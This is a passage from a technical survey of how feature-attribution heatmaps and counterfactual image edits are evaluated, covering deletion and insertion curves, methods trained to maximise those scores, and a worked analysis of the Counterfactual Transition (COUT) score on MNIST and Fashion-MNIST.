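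Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain*, repeated the analysis with 14 heatmap methods, eight image collections and more scores. Most pairs of different scores again had low correlations. Versions of the same score with different fills had higher correlations, from 0.54 to 0.89 for deletion and insertion on ImageNet. Unlike Tomsett and colleagues, they found strong negative correlations between the MoRF and LeRF areas. A good map has a low MoRF area and a high LeRF area under their definitions, so a negative correlation means the two orders agree. They recorded logits rather than probabilities and used different networks, and either difference could explain the reversal.

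### Rank non-equivalence

Shanklin and colleagues prove that better experiments would not make some common scores agree, which measured correlations alone cannot show. They call two scores rank-non-equivalent if, for some model and input, the scores rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Their proof covers infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness. Infidelity is the squared error when the heatmap's values are used to predict how the output will change. Sufficiency is the drop in output when only the top-ranked features are kept, and comprehensiveness is the drop when only those features are removed.

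The proof uses a model with four features, whose output ranges from 0 to 20 and never falls when a feature is added. Removing only feature 1, 2, 3 or 4 lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 or 1 respectively. The three explanations give the features the values (12, 3, 2, 1), (2, 4, 3, 1) and (2, 1, 4, 3). Sufficiency and comprehensiveness use each explanation's top two features. The proof doesn't include the curve scores, so the last two columns give scores calculated from the same model with a zero fill.

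| Ranking | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low) | Comprehensiveness (high) | Deletion area (low) | Insertion area (high) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0 | 19 | 14 | 6 | 7.5 |
| 2, 3, 1, 4 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 | 8 | 9 |
| 3, 4, 1, 2 | 28 | 14 | 19 | 7.25 | 8.25 |

Deletion and insertion rank the three explanations in opposite orders. Removing feature 1 causes the largest drop, so the first ranking is best on deletion. But features 1 and 2 alone produce an output of only 1, while features 2 and 3 produce 7, so the second ranking is best on insertion. Deletion and comprehensiveness also disagree, although both remove the top-ranked features. Comprehensiveness depends only on the output after two removals, while the deletion area also reflects how early the output drops.

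Shanklin and colleagues then rewrite eight scores in a common form that specifies which altered inputs the tester compares with the original, which response counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. For AOPC, which they class as a score of dependence, the altered inputs lack the top-ranked features, a drop in output is favourable, and the score is the mean drop. For the insertion area, which they class as a score of retained support, the altered inputs contain only the top-ranked features on a blurred background, a high output is favourable, and the score is a weighted mean of the outputs.

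### Better localisation without clearly better faithfulness

Researchers sometimes train a network to produce better heatmaps. Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, examine one such technique on brain scans. It penalises the network when the Grad-CAM map of a flipped or cropped scan differs from the original scan's map after the same flip or crop. They trained two ResNet-50 networks, one with this penalty and one without, to distinguish three kinds of tumour in 3,064 scan slices from 233 patients. Radiologists had outlined the tumours on these slices.

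| Measure | Ordinary training | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Classification accuracy | 93.63% | 94.87% |
| Peak of the map inside the tumour | 27.24% | 36.02% |
| Share of the map's total value inside the tumour | 11.17% | 18.01% |
| Insertion area (high is good) | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Deletion area (low is good) | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| Region removal score (high is good) | 0.57 | 0.57 |

The maps moved towards the tumours, while one faithfulness score improved, one worsened and one stayed the same. Akter and colleagues conclude that better localisation is not evidence of better faithfulness and that papers should report the two separately. Earlier work had also shown that the type of tumour can be predicted from parts of the scans in this dataset that lie outside the tumour, so a faithful map might well highlight some of those parts.

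Insertion may have improved and deletion worsened only because the maps come from two different networks. Both areas rose by 0.05, so insertion minus deletion is 0.37 in each column. A network that keeps a higher probability on damaged scans would produce this pattern even if its maps were no better or worse. The changes are also smaller than the standard deviations across the five data splits, which were 0.06 to 0.07. The study therefore supports its warning against inferring faithfulness from localisation, but is weak evidence that insertion and deletion measure different things.

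### Noisy measures of one thing, or sound measures of several

The scores may disagree because they are noisy measures of a single property, faithfulness, in which case better experiments should make them converge. Or each score may be a sound measure of a different property, and they will continue to disagree even in careful experiments.

Some evidence suggests that the disagreement between scores is noise. Rong and colleagues' less detectable fill brought the MoRF and LeRF rankings much closer together, so much of the earlier disagreement came from the fill. Similarly, *DocXEval* (2026), which compares explanations of models that read documents, found that one score correlated moderately (around 0.5 to 0.65) with most of the other faithfulness scores. Infidelity and monotonicity correlated with none of the others, and they were also the only ones that could not reliably tell the explanation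 methods apart.

*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) tested heatmaps for a vision transformer on breast scans. It blocked the model's attention to the removed patches, which avoids much of the problem with fills because none is needed. Grad-CAM and gradient attention rollout, a method that traces attention through the layers, were the best two of six methods on both tests. They tied on deletion at 0.336, against 0.512 for a random order, and scored 0.637 and 0.621 on insertion, against 0.505. The two tests gave consistent results for these large differences, but Grad-SAM was third on deletion and last on insertion. With only 116 test scans and wide, overlapping intervals, this drop could be due to chance.

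The constructed examples show that insertion and deletion reward different properties. Nothing in the two-pairs classifier is random or out of distribution, yet the two tests still give their best scores to different rankings. Hama and colleagues describe a case with photographs, in which inserting pixels into a blurred image may show that a classification depends on many pixels, while replacing pixels with those of an adversarial image may overturn it after only a few. They regard both results as correct because the tests address different issues.

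The insertion and deletion areas also disagree on real heatmaps, in a pattern that noise alone would not produce. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) introduces a method that divides the photograph into a grid, and tests the method on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with different grid sizes. As the grid became finer, the deletion area improved from 0.097 to 0.090, but the insertion area worsened from 0.402 to 0.340. Sharp maps did better on deletion, while spread-out maps did better on insertion. Gevaert and colleagues found a similar split between coarse and fine maps, and suggest that the underlying concepts may be necessity and sufficiency. SEAMS is consistent with this, since its small sets of sufficient pixels did better in the LeRF test than in the MoRF test.

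Shanklin and colleagues also argue that the scores measure different properties, because their common form reproduces each score exactly, so the scores differ in what they define rather than in how well they compute it. But exactly defined scores can still be noisy measures of the same property, just as two school exams with different questions and marking schemes can be imperfect measures of the same ability. Their better argument is that an explanation can be accurate only if it amounts to a definite claim, and a heatmap alone doesn't. Its top pixels could be the ones the output depends on, or the ones that are enough to produce it. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, make the same point about the methods that produce heatmaps, which rest on different assumptions about what it means for a feature to be absent and what to compare the input with.

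So the scores measure different properties, and they measure them with noise. It is still unclear how much of their disagreement on real networks comes from the difference in properties and how much comes from noise. A larger version of the breast-scan experiment could help answer this, since a difference in rankings that persisted over thousands of images without any fill would be hard to attribute to noise.

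The choice of score depends on what the explanation is for. Shanklin and colleagues use the example of American lenders, who must send people they refuse a notice stating the principal reasons. A short credit history and heavy use of available credit together raise an applicant's predicted risk by 4, but neither raises it alone. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values split the joint effect, giving 2 to each of the first two factors, so a notice with two reasons would list the missed payments and the inquiries. Yet correcting the credit-use figure alone would lower the risk by 4, more than correcting either of the listed factors.

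The curves disagree in the same way when factors replace pixels and the fill is an approved applicant's profile. The Shapley order has an insertion area of 4.69 and a deletion area of 3.81. An order that starts with credit use, then missed payments, inquiries and credit history, has areas of 3.31 and 3.19, which is worse on insertion but better on deletion. This second order is more useful to an applicant who wants to know which entry to check for errors. But ranking factors by their individual effects isn't a general solution either, because it fails when either of two bad factors is enough to trigger a penalty.

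## Explanations built to maximise the area

If a better area means a better heatmap, researchers could search directly for the heatmap with the best area instead of making one and scoring it afterwards. Walker, Jha and Ewetz (2025), in *Metric-Driven Attributions for Vision Transformers*, ask why the field doesn't do this and propose a method, MDA, that does. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) had already searched for explanations with the best sufficiency and comprehensiveness. Two 2026 papers train networks to produce such heatmaps in a fraction of a second.

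### RISE and its own tests

RISE doesn't optimise an area, but its pixel values already resemble what its tests reward. Petsiuk and colleagues define a pixel's importance as the expected class score when a random mask keeps that pixel:

importance of pixel i = E[class score of the masked image | pixel i kept]

The insertion area is also an average class score over partly masked images. For an additive classifier, the two agree exactly. Suppose pixel i adds cᵢ to the output when it is visible, and the masks keep each pixel independently with probability p. The importance of pixel i is then

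cᵢ + p × (sum of the other contributions) = p × (sum of all contributions) + (1 − p) × cᵢ

The first term on the right is the same for every pixel, so RISE ranks pixels by contribution. With a zero fill, this ranking gives the best possible deletion and insertion areas. RISE therefore won in 2018 partly because its definition of importance matches the test's.

The match is less close when pixels interact. For the classifier that needs either a and b or c and d, masks that keep half the pixels give all four an importance of 5/8, but the best insertion ranking must put one pair first. RISE also averages over thousands of masks, so one strange image has little influence. Petsiuk and colleagues warn that masking pixels independently may cause adversarial effects, and they enlarge coarse 7 by 7 masks to avoid this. A method that directly maximises the area needs its own safeguard against these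 effects.

### Searching for the best order

The area depends only on the order in which the heatmap ranks the regions, so finding the best heatmap means searching the possible orders, of which there are about 10⁸⁹ for 64 regions. A greedy search builds one order by repeatedly trying every remaining region and keeping the one that raises the classifier's output most. This takes 2,080 classifier runs for 64 regions, but 1.26 billion for the individual pixels of a 224 by 224 image.

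Greedy search can also miss the best order. For example, given three regions, a model might output 0.3 for A alone, 0.1 for B or C alone, 0.4 for A with either B or C, 0.9 for B and C together, and 1 for all three. Greedy search starts with A and gets the insertion curve 0, 0.3, 0.4, 1, with an area of 0.40. The order B, C, A gives 0, 0.1, 0.9, 1, with an area of 0.50.

Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*, deal with this by searching for a good set before searching for an order. Their method, TRACE, samples many sets of a fixed size, keeps those with the highest scores, and makes their regions more likely to be sampled in the next round. Greedy search then continues from the best set. TRACE raised the insertion area from 0.772 to 0.889 in one example, where a vision-language model wrongly answered "yes" to a question about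 an image.

Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, use beam search to rank the words in a sentence so as to maximise comprehensiveness minus sufficiency, averaged over all numbers of top-ranked words. They tested it on film-review sentences averaging 19 words. The search scored 0.720 when it kept 100 partial rankings at a time, against 0.649 for LIME, the best existing method. Keeping only one partial ranking scored 0.697 and took 0.38 seconds, less than a tenth of LIME's time.

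### Ra-NEM

In *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026) attach a small network to a trained classifier, which stays unchanged. The small network takes the classifier's internal features as input and outputs a heatmap. They call the method Ra-NEM.

The insertion area is the average class probability over every possible number k of restored pixels. The probability at one random k is therefore an unbiased estimate of the area, and training uses it as follows:

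1. Compute a heatmap for a photograph.
2. Add random noise to each pixel's value and keep the k pixels with the highest totals.
3. Fill the other pixels with zeros, a blur or random noise, choosing the fill at random.
4. Run the classifier and record the probability of the class it gave the intact photograph.
5. Adjust the small network to raise that probability.

The noise in step 2 comes from a Gumbel distribution, which makes the step equivalent to drawing k pixels one at a time without replacement, where pixels with higher values are more likely to be drawn. Training therefore covers different orders.

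The selection has no useful gradient, because a small change in a pixel's value usually leaves the same k pixels selected. Ra-NEM therefore uses an all-or-nothing mask to make the image and a smooth mask to compute the gradient. The smooth mask applies a sigmoid, an S-shaped function from 0 to 1, to the difference between each value and the k-th highest. With k = 2 and noisy values of 2, 1, 0.5 and −1, the all-or-nothing mask is 1, 1, 0, 0 and the smooth mask is 0.73, 0.50, 0.38, 0.12.

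Møller and colleagues use six values of k per photograph. Under their error bound for a curve whose values span 0 to 1, the average of six random points could miss the true area by more than 0.5 up to 10 percent of the time. They reduce this error by taking one value from each of six equal ranges, and training averages out much of the rest.

Training keeps only the top-ranked pixels, so it optimises insertion with three fills and doesn't directly target the usual deletion test. Møller and colleagues say that it optimises both areas, since insertion and deletion are equivalent under one fill, but their formula for the deletion curve removes the lowest-ranked pixels first.

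They also prove that the ranking with the best area contains the best set of every size, provided those sets are nested. In the example with A, B and C, the best single region is A and the best pair is B and C, so no heatmap can show both.

Ra-NEM was trained on 10,000 ImageNet photographs for each of four classifiers and tested on 1,000 other photographs. The score is the insertion area with a blur minus the deletion area with zeros. NEMt, an earlier method, also trains a small network, but to find a set of pixels rather than a ranking.

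| Method | ResNet50 | ConvNeXt | VGG16 | ViT | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ra-NEM | 0.607 | 0.468 | 0.395 | 0.506 | 0.494 |
| NEMt | 0.505 | 0.440 | 0.304 | 0.443 | 0.423 |
| RISE | 0.568 | 0.253 | 0.532 | 0.336 | 0.422 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.397 | 0.332 | 0.313 | 0.456 | 0.374 |

Ra-NEM came first on three classifiers but only fifth of nine on VGG16. Its lead over the runner-up was highly significant (p < 0.001) only on ConvNeXt. Elsewhere, the paper overstates Ra-NEM's lead over gradient methods by comparing its score on ResNet50 with gradient scores that match the averages over all four classifiers.

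Training took 12 to 16 minutes per classifier on one graphics card. After that, a heatmap took about 0.004 seconds, against 12.8 for RISE.

### Learn to Rank

*Learn to Rank* calls its method AHA, for "amortized hybrid attribution". Its objective is the deletion area minus the insertion area, which training makes as low as possible, plus a small penalty for isolated peaks in the heatmap. Instead of sampling a selection of pixels, AHA computes a soft version of the whole ranking:

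1. Divide the heatmap into a grid of K regions and average the values in each.
2. Compare each region's value with K evenly spaced targets, one for each rank. The similarity is minus the squared difference.
3. Add Gumbel noise, divide by a "temperature" and exponentiate.
4. Rescale the rows and columns of the resulting table in turn, 30 times, so that each sums to about 1. Each entry now gives the degree to which a region holds a rank.
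5. For each k, add up a region's entries for the first k ranks. The total is the strength with which the region is removed or restored at that step.

Two regions might have values of 0.9 and 0.6, with targets of 1 and 0.5, a temperature of 1 and no noise. The first region then ranks first to a degree of only 0.54, so the first step removes about half of each. If the values differ by 3 instead of 0.3, the degree is 0.82. Training therefore rewards well-separated values, although the finished test depends only on their order.

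The grid size varies at random between 7 by 7 and 28 by 28 regions, and the grid's position shifts too. This reduces the computation needed for training and makes it harder for AHA to exploit individual pixels. Ra-NEM ranks individual pixels, and Petsiuk and colleagues avoided masking at that level.

AHA generates its heatmaps with a decoder that takes the class to explain and the photograph's features from DINOv3, a separate pretrained image network. The classifier is used only in training, where its outputs determine the loss. An optional refinement trains the decoder for a few more steps on the photograph being explained, using the same objective.

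The main test covers all 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs and averages over black, mean-colour and blurred fills. These are the results for the vision transformer ViT-B/16 and its predicted class. The TIS method removes subsets of the transformer's image patches and records how the output changes.

| Method | Deletion (low is good) | Insertion (high) | Insertion minus deletion (high) | Seconds per image |
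|---|---|---|---|---|
| AHA, three refinement steps | 0.122 | 0.649 | 0.527 | 0.547 |
| TIS | 0.142 | 0.638 | 0.496 | 1.167 |
| AHA | 0.138 | 0.611 | 0.473 | 0.016 |
| MDA | 0.156 | 0.611 | 0.456 | 13.645 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.186 | 0.554 | 0.369 | 0.251 |

Without refinement, AHA had a worse combined score than TIS. On the convolutional network ConvNeXt, AHA had a much better deletion area than Grad-CAM (0.174 against 0.275) but a worse insertion area (0.591 against 0.627), and refinement didn't close the insertion gap.

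Training took about 4.5 hours on four graphics cards for each classifier. With that time included, AHA becomes faster than MDA after about 1,200 images and faster than TIS after about 14,000.

### Definition or proxy

Zhou and Shah argue that if the score is what people mean by quality, there is no reason to use a method like LIME that scores worse. Møller and colleagues argue similarly that if faithfulness as the curves define it is desirable, optimising the curves is the principled way to get it. On this view, using a network to maximise the area is not cheating.

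The argument requires choosing an area, though, because the best ranking for insertion can differ from the best ranking for deletion, as it does for the two-pairs classifier. It also requires choosing a fill, because the order an optimiser returns can change with the fill, as the best order does in the two-pixel model of Picard and colleagues.

If the area is only a proxy for faithfulness, optimisation can also find adversarial orders, in which the blacked-out pixels form a pattern that disrupts the classifier's prediction. *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (2022) describes the general problem as an instance of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Even if a score tracked quality among methods that weren't designed for it, it may not do so among methods built to maximise it.

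Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) show in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* how far such scores can be inflated. They wrapped a text classifier in a program that detects whether a text is intact, contains only the explanation's words, or lacks them. The program passes intact texts to the original classifier and, for the others, outputs whatever probability gives the best score. On film reviews, the comprehensiveness score of one method rose from 0.18 to 0.89, with no change in accuracy on intact reviews. The score for random explanations rose from 0.01 to 0.65, above the 0.38 that LIME scored without the wrapper.

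Ra-NEM and AHA can't do this because they don't change the classifier. But the experiment shows that a classifier's behaviour on intact inputs hardly constrains its outputs on altered ones, and an optimiser searches the altered inputs for a better score.

### Changing the fill, the score and the network

A heatmap that exploits one fill should score badly with another. Ra-NEM beat RISE and integrated gradients on ConvNeXt whether the test used zeros, noise or a blur, though its lead over RISE fell from 0.199 with zeros to 0.063 with a blur. But it had been trained with all three fills. Møller and colleagues' results for a version trained only with noise are stronger evidence that what Ra-NEM learned on ConvNeXt was not specific to one fill. That version scored 0.465 on the standard test, which uses a blur and zeros, against 0.468 for the version trained with all three.

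Using AHA without refinement, *Learn to Rank* tried two other scores on 5,000 photographs. These were ROAD, which fills each gap from the neighbouring pixels, and MAS, which also takes the sizes of the heatmap's values into account. Higher is better in each column.

| Method | Insertion minus deletion | ROAD, LeRF minus MoRF | MAS, insertion minus deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| AHA | 0.716 | 0.555 | 0.471 |
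| MDA | 0.624 | 0.498 | 0.497 |
| TIS | 0.565 | 0.543 | 0.230 |

*Learn to Rank* takes these results as confirmation that AHA's advantage isn't an artefact of its objective. AHA stays first on ROAD, but its lead over TIS shrinks from 0.151 to 0.012, and MDA drops from ahead of TIS to behind it. AHA and MDA, which were built to maximise the areas, therefore lose most or all of their advantage over TIS, which wasn't. The scales differ somewhat, so the size of the loss is uncertain, but MDA's fall behind TIS doesn't depend on the scale. MAS is a less independent check because it extends the insertion and deletion tests.

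Ra-NEM also did well on a score that its training didn't target. When pixels were removed in order from its top-ranked down, ResNet50's predicted class changed after an average of 16.8 percent of the image had been removed, compared with 24.2 percent for RISE. On ConvNeXt, the averages were 21.2 percent for Ra-NEM and 43.8 percent for RISE. The score still relies on deleting pixels and replacing them with zeros, so it can't rule out adversarial pixel orders.

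Zhou and Shah checked for such orders by adding random noise to their rankings. If the search had relied on lucky combinations of words, its scores should have fallen sharply. They fell only slightly faster than those of other methods, and the search still did best on the scores it had optimised, even after many words had changed places.

Zhou and Shah also built cases with a known answer by giving film reviews random labels, inserting text that revealed the label, and training a new classifier on the result. When the insertion was a single word, beam search, LIME and occlusion all found it every time. When it was a sentence, added to the reviews of only one class, beam search ranked 92 percent of the inserted words at the top, against 84 percent for LIME. With sentences added to both classes, beam search fell to 67 percent and LIME to 72. They argue that the score no longer matches the task,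 because removing words from a review of one class doesn't turn it into a review of the other. The classifier may also need only one word of the sentence, in which case a faithful explanation would omit the rest.

The last check randomises the classifier's weights, which should change the heatmap if it reflects the classifier. Ra-NEM's heatmaps before and after had an average rank correlation of 0.051, and Møller and colleagues conclude that the method hasn't learned a shortcut such as outlining the object. But this result doesn't rule out such a shortcut, because the small network gets its input from the classifier's features. Scrambling the classifier would therefore scramble the heatmap even if the small network had learned only to outline objects. Retraining Ra-NEM on the randomised classifier would be more informative.

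For AHA without refinement, randomising the classifier's weights would not change the heatmap for a given class, because the classifier plays no part in making it. *Learn to Rank* tests this case better by fine-tuning ViT-B/16 on photographs with a small white circle in every picture of sunglasses, until the classifier recognised all sunglasses with the circle. AHA, trained on the original classifier, first marked the usual features of sunglasses, but its heatmap shifted to the circle over five refinement steps. A user who skipped refinement would get a plausible but wrong explanation.

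*Learn to Rank* also used an AHA trained for one classifier, ViT-B/32, to explain another, ViT-B/16. The combined score fell only from 0.715 to 0.650, still above MDA's 0.624, even though MDA had optimised its heatmaps for ViT-B/16 itself. The paper suggests that the two classifiers rely on similar parts of objects. Another possibility is that AHA has mostly learned where objects are, and that this is enough for a high score on photographs that the classifier labels correctly.

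## The Counterfactual Transition score, step by step

Khorram and Li designed the Counterfactual Transition score (COUT) because heatmap tests don't account for the class that a counterfactual is meant to reach. They were responding to the 2018 paper on ExplainGAN, which generates a counterfactual and a mask of the changed area. That paper scored the masks as heatmaps.

COUT records the classifier's outputs for both the original and target classes, and it fills in pixels from the counterfactual image itself. If a program has to turn a handwritten 4 into a 9 but produces an image classified as a 7, the output for "4" drops sharply, just as it would after a successful edit, so a test that records only that output can't detect the failure. A heatmap test fills the ranked pixels with zeros, a blur or noise, so two edits that change the same pixels by the same amounts get the same score even if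 they produce different images.

### The algorithm

COUT is an adaptation of the deletion test. The tester needs a classifier, a query image, its counterfactual and a number of steps T:

1. Take the absolute difference between the two images at each pixel and rescale the differences to lie between 0 and 1. This is the change mask.
2. Sort the pixels from most to least changed and split them into T batches of equal size.
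3. Run the classifier on the query image and record its outputs for the query class and the counterfactual class.
4. Copy the first batch of pixels from the counterfactual into the query image and record both outputs again.
5. Repeat with the next batch until the image is identical to the counterfactual.
6. Measure the area under each of the two curves and subtract the query-class area from the counterfactual-class area.

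Khorram and Li call each area an AUPC, for "area under the perturbation curve". They use the deletion test's trapezoid rule, which gives the first and last outputs half weight. The score is then

COUT = AUPC of the counterfactual class − AUPC of the query class

For a whole collection, each area is the average over the tested images. The query-class curve works like a deletion curve, where a low area is good, and the counterfactual-class curve works like an insertion curve, where a high area is good. COUT is also the counterfactual-class output minus the query-class output, averaged over the transition, because subtracting the two areas is equivalent to subtracting the outputs at each step and then taking the area.

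Take a query image of four pixels with brightness values of 0.1, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.3, and a counterfactual with values of 0.9, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.3. The differences are 0.8, 0.4, 0.2 and 0, which become a mask of 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0. With T = 4, the tester inserts one pixel at a time:

| Pixels inserted | Image |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1, 0.9, 0.5, 0.3 |
| 1 | 0.9, 0.9, 0.5, 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.9, 0.5, 0.5, 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.9, 0.5, 0.7, 0.3 |
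| 4 | 0.9, 0.5, 0.7, 0.3 |

The last step changes nothing, because the fourth pixel is the same in both images. Rescaling the mask doesn't affect the score, because the pixels stay in the same order.

Khorram and Li don't give the value of T that they used. The tester must also choose how to combine a colour pixel's three differences into one. In *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations*, Farid, Schrodi and colleagues (2023) write the mask as a rescaled L1 norm, which for a single pixel means adding up the three absolute differences.

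Ties among unchanged pixels, such as the black background of a handwritten digit, don't matter because copying those pixels has no effect. Ties matter more among changed pixels, as they do for heatmap methods that produce masks. ExplainGAN supplies its own mask, so its ranking doesn't have to follow the sizes of the changes.

### A fast edit, a slow edit and a misdirected one

A classifier gives a handwritten 4 a probability of 0.95 for "4" and 0.05 for "9". Two programs edit the digit, and the classifier gives both finished images a probability of 0.95 for "9". Most of the change in probability comes with the first quarter of the pixels in the fast edit and with the last quarter in the slow edit. If "4" and "9" are the only classes, the probability of "4" is 1 minus that of "9" at every step.

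For the fast edit, the area for "9" is

(0.025 + 0.7 + 0.9 + 0.95 + 0.475) / 4 = 0.7625

The area for "4" is 0.2375, and COUT is 0.525. For the slow edit, the two areas swap and COUT is −0.525. Both edits would score equally well on a validity check.

The misdirected edit requires a classifier with a third class. It lowers the probability of "4" as the fast edit does, from 0.95 to 0.3, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.05, but the lost probability goes to "7", and "9" stays at 0.05.

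| Edit | "9" at 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | AUPC for "9" | AUPC for "4" | COUT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0.05 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.7625 | 0.2375 | 0.525 |
| Slow | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.95 | 0.2375 | 0.7625 | −0.525 |
| Misdirected | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.2375 | −0.1875 |

A test that tracked only the probability of "4" would give the fast and misdirected edits the same area, 0.2375. COUT separates them by more than 0.7, as Khorram and Li intended. But it also ranks the misdirected edit above the slow one, although only the slow edit of those two produces a 9. The misdirected edit lowers the probability of "4" early, which raises its score enough to offset never reaching the intended class.

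The score depends on the number of steps, T, as heatmap scores do. With T = 2, the fast and slow edits score 0.40 and −0.40. With T = 1, the whole image changes at once and both edits score 0.

### Range, ceiling and baseline

When a classifier has only two classes, their probabilities add up to 1 at every step, so their areas do too. Substituting 1 minus the counterfactual area for the query area gives

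COUT = 2 × AUPC of the counterfactual class − 1

So with two classes, the second curve adds no information. *Global Counterfactual Directions* (2024) correctly describes the two-class score as the difference between the areas for the positive and negative classes, but either area alone would rank the edits in the same order. Khorram and Li's objection to following only the query class also doesn't apply here, because any probability the query class loses must go to the counterfactual class. It does apply to classifiers with three or more classes, like those in their experiment.

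Khorram and Li give the range of COUT as −1 to 1. An edit that has no effect on a fully confident classifier does score −1. No edit can score 1, because both curves start at the unedited query image. In the best case, the classifier starts out certain of the query class and becomes certain of the counterfactual class after one batch. The counterfactual-class outputs are then 0, 1, 1, …, 1, and the areas are

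AUPC of the counterfactual class = (0 + (T − 1) + 1/2) / T = 1 − 1/(2T)

AUPC of the query class = 1/(2T)

COUT = 1 − 1/T

The highest possible score is therefore 0.75 with four steps, 0.9 with ten and 0.98 with fifty. It is slightly higher if the classifier is not certain at the start. For the digit with starting probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05, it is 0.7625 instead of 0.75. Scores from tests with different values of T are comparable only if both values are large.

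If the classifier switches from complete certainty of one class to complete certainty of the other after a share s of the pixels has been changed, and the steps are many and small, COUT is 1 − 2s. A score of 0.5 then means the switch came after a quarter of the pixels, and a score of 0 means it came halfway. For gradual curves this reading is only approximate, as it is for the deletion area.

COUT needs no separate baseline because its curves run from one complete image to another. It therefore avoids the choice of fill that changed so many deletion rankings.

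The intermediate images can still look strange. Khorram and Li criticise an earlier method for pasting pieces of one image into another, because this creates irregular edges and makes the result look less natural. Their own score depends on images made in much the same way, by pasting the most altered pixels into an otherwise unedited picture. The problem is milder when the counterfactual keeps the original's pose and outline, because the pasted pixels then fit their surroundings better. Only the two end points avoid the problem entirely, and together they have the weight of a single step in the score.

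The last point in COUT shows whether the finished image reaches the intended class, so it depends on the explanation, unlike the last point of a heatmap's curve. With 50 steps, however, that point has only 1 percent of the weight in each area. A failed edit usually scores badly because the counterfactual class's probability stays below the original class's throughout. Khorram and Li describe COUT as a measure of both validity and sparsity, and Farid and colleagues list it among their validity scores.

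### The experiment on digits and clothes

Khorram and Li tested five methods, including their own, on the MNIST digits and on Fashion-MNIST, which contains pictures of clothes and shoes. Both collections have ten classes of greyscale images, each 28 by 28 pixels. The classifiers had the same design and correctly labelled 99.4 percent of the MNIST test images and 91.5 percent of the Fashion-MNIST test images.

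The methods had to change images between classes that look alike: 3 and 8, 4 and 9, and 5 and 6 for the digits, and coat and shirt, T-shirt and pullover, and sneaker and boot for the clothes. These were the five methods:

- C3LT, Khorram and Li's method, uses a generator, a network that turns a short list of numbers into an image. A small added network learns how to alter the list so that the resulting image belongs to the counterfactual class. Its training penalises large and scattered changes, and requires that a reverse transformation restore the original.
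- ExplainGAN generates the new content and the mask together. Khorram and Li could find no public code for it, so they wrote their own version and chose its settings themselves.
- CEM, from Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Explanations based on the Missing*, looks for what must be minimally present in an image, and what must be absent from it, for the classification to hold. Khorram and Li used its search for a minimal change that alters the class.
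- CVE, from Goyal, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, takes a second image that the classifier already assigns to the counterfactual class. It copies small regions of that image's internal features into those of the query image, one at a time. At each step it tries every possible replacement and keeps the one that most raises the counterfactual class's output.
- The standard adversarial attack could change each pixel of a digit by at most 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1.

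On MNIST, the results were as follows:

| Method | AUPC, counterfactual class (high is good) | AUPC, query class (low) | COUT (high) | Validity (high) | Proximity (low) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C3LT | 0.980 | 0.031 | 0.948 | 0.999 | 0.072 |
| ExplainGAN | 0.967 | 0.040 | 0.927 | 0.997 | 0.074 |
| Adversarial attack | 0.737 | 0.266 | 0.471 | 0.998 | 0.229 |
| CEM | 0.301 | 0.555 | −0.253 | 0.469 | 0.016 |
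| CVE | 0.209 | 0.767 | −0.557 | 0.231 | 0.055 |

COUT ranked the methods in the same order on Fashion-MNIST:

| Method | AUPC, counterfactual class | AUPC, query class | COUT | Validity | Proximity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C3LT | 0.958 | 0.052 | 0.906 | 1.000 | 0.116 |
| ExplainGAN | 0.920 | 0.062 | 0.858 | 0.998 | 0.135 |
| Adversarial attack | 0.732 | 0.481 | 0.251 | 1.000 | 0.196 |
| CEM | 0.347 | 0.427 | −0.080 | 0.620 | 0.013 |
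| CVE | 0.275 | 0.638 | −0.363 | 0.145 | 0.054 |

The two methods that often failed to reach the intended class received the negative scores. Khorram and Li also explain the scores this way, noting that the output for the counterfactual class never rose far. Ranking the methods by proximity would have put CEM first.

COUT is most useful for comparing the three methods with nearly perfect validity. The adversarial attack and C3LT have nearly the same validity, but their COUT scores on MNIST are 0.471 and 0.948. If the switches were abrupt, these scores would correspond to changing about 26 percent and 3 percent of the pixels. The attack's mean change of 0.229 was close to its limit of 0.25, so it must have changed most pixels by nearly the maximum. Its change mask is therefore almost flat, and the tester inserts the pixels in a nearly arbitrary order, which helps to explain the attack's lower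 score.

C3LT's lead over ExplainGAN is much smaller, at 0.021 on the digits and 0.048 on the clothes. Khorram and Li report no error figures for these scores, and they used their own reconstruction of ExplainGAN.

### Whether the second curve changed anything

The experiment offers little evidence that COUT needs both curves. The counterfactual-class area alone ranks the five methods in the same order as COUT on both collections, and the query-class area alone does so on MNIST. On Fashion-MNIST, the query-class area puts CEM ahead of the adversarial attack, 0.427 to 0.481, while COUT puts the attack ahead. Khorram and Li wanted this kind of correction, since CEM reached the intended class far less often.

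The attack's two areas on Fashion-MNIST can't both be right if the outputs are probabilities. The probabilities of two classes add up to at most 1, so their areas must too, but 0.732 for the counterfactual class and 0.481 for the query class add up to 1.213. If the query-class area is right, the counterfactual-class area is at most 0.519 and COUT is at most 0.038. If the counterfactual-class area is right, COUT is at least 0.464. The printed score of 0.251 fits neither case.

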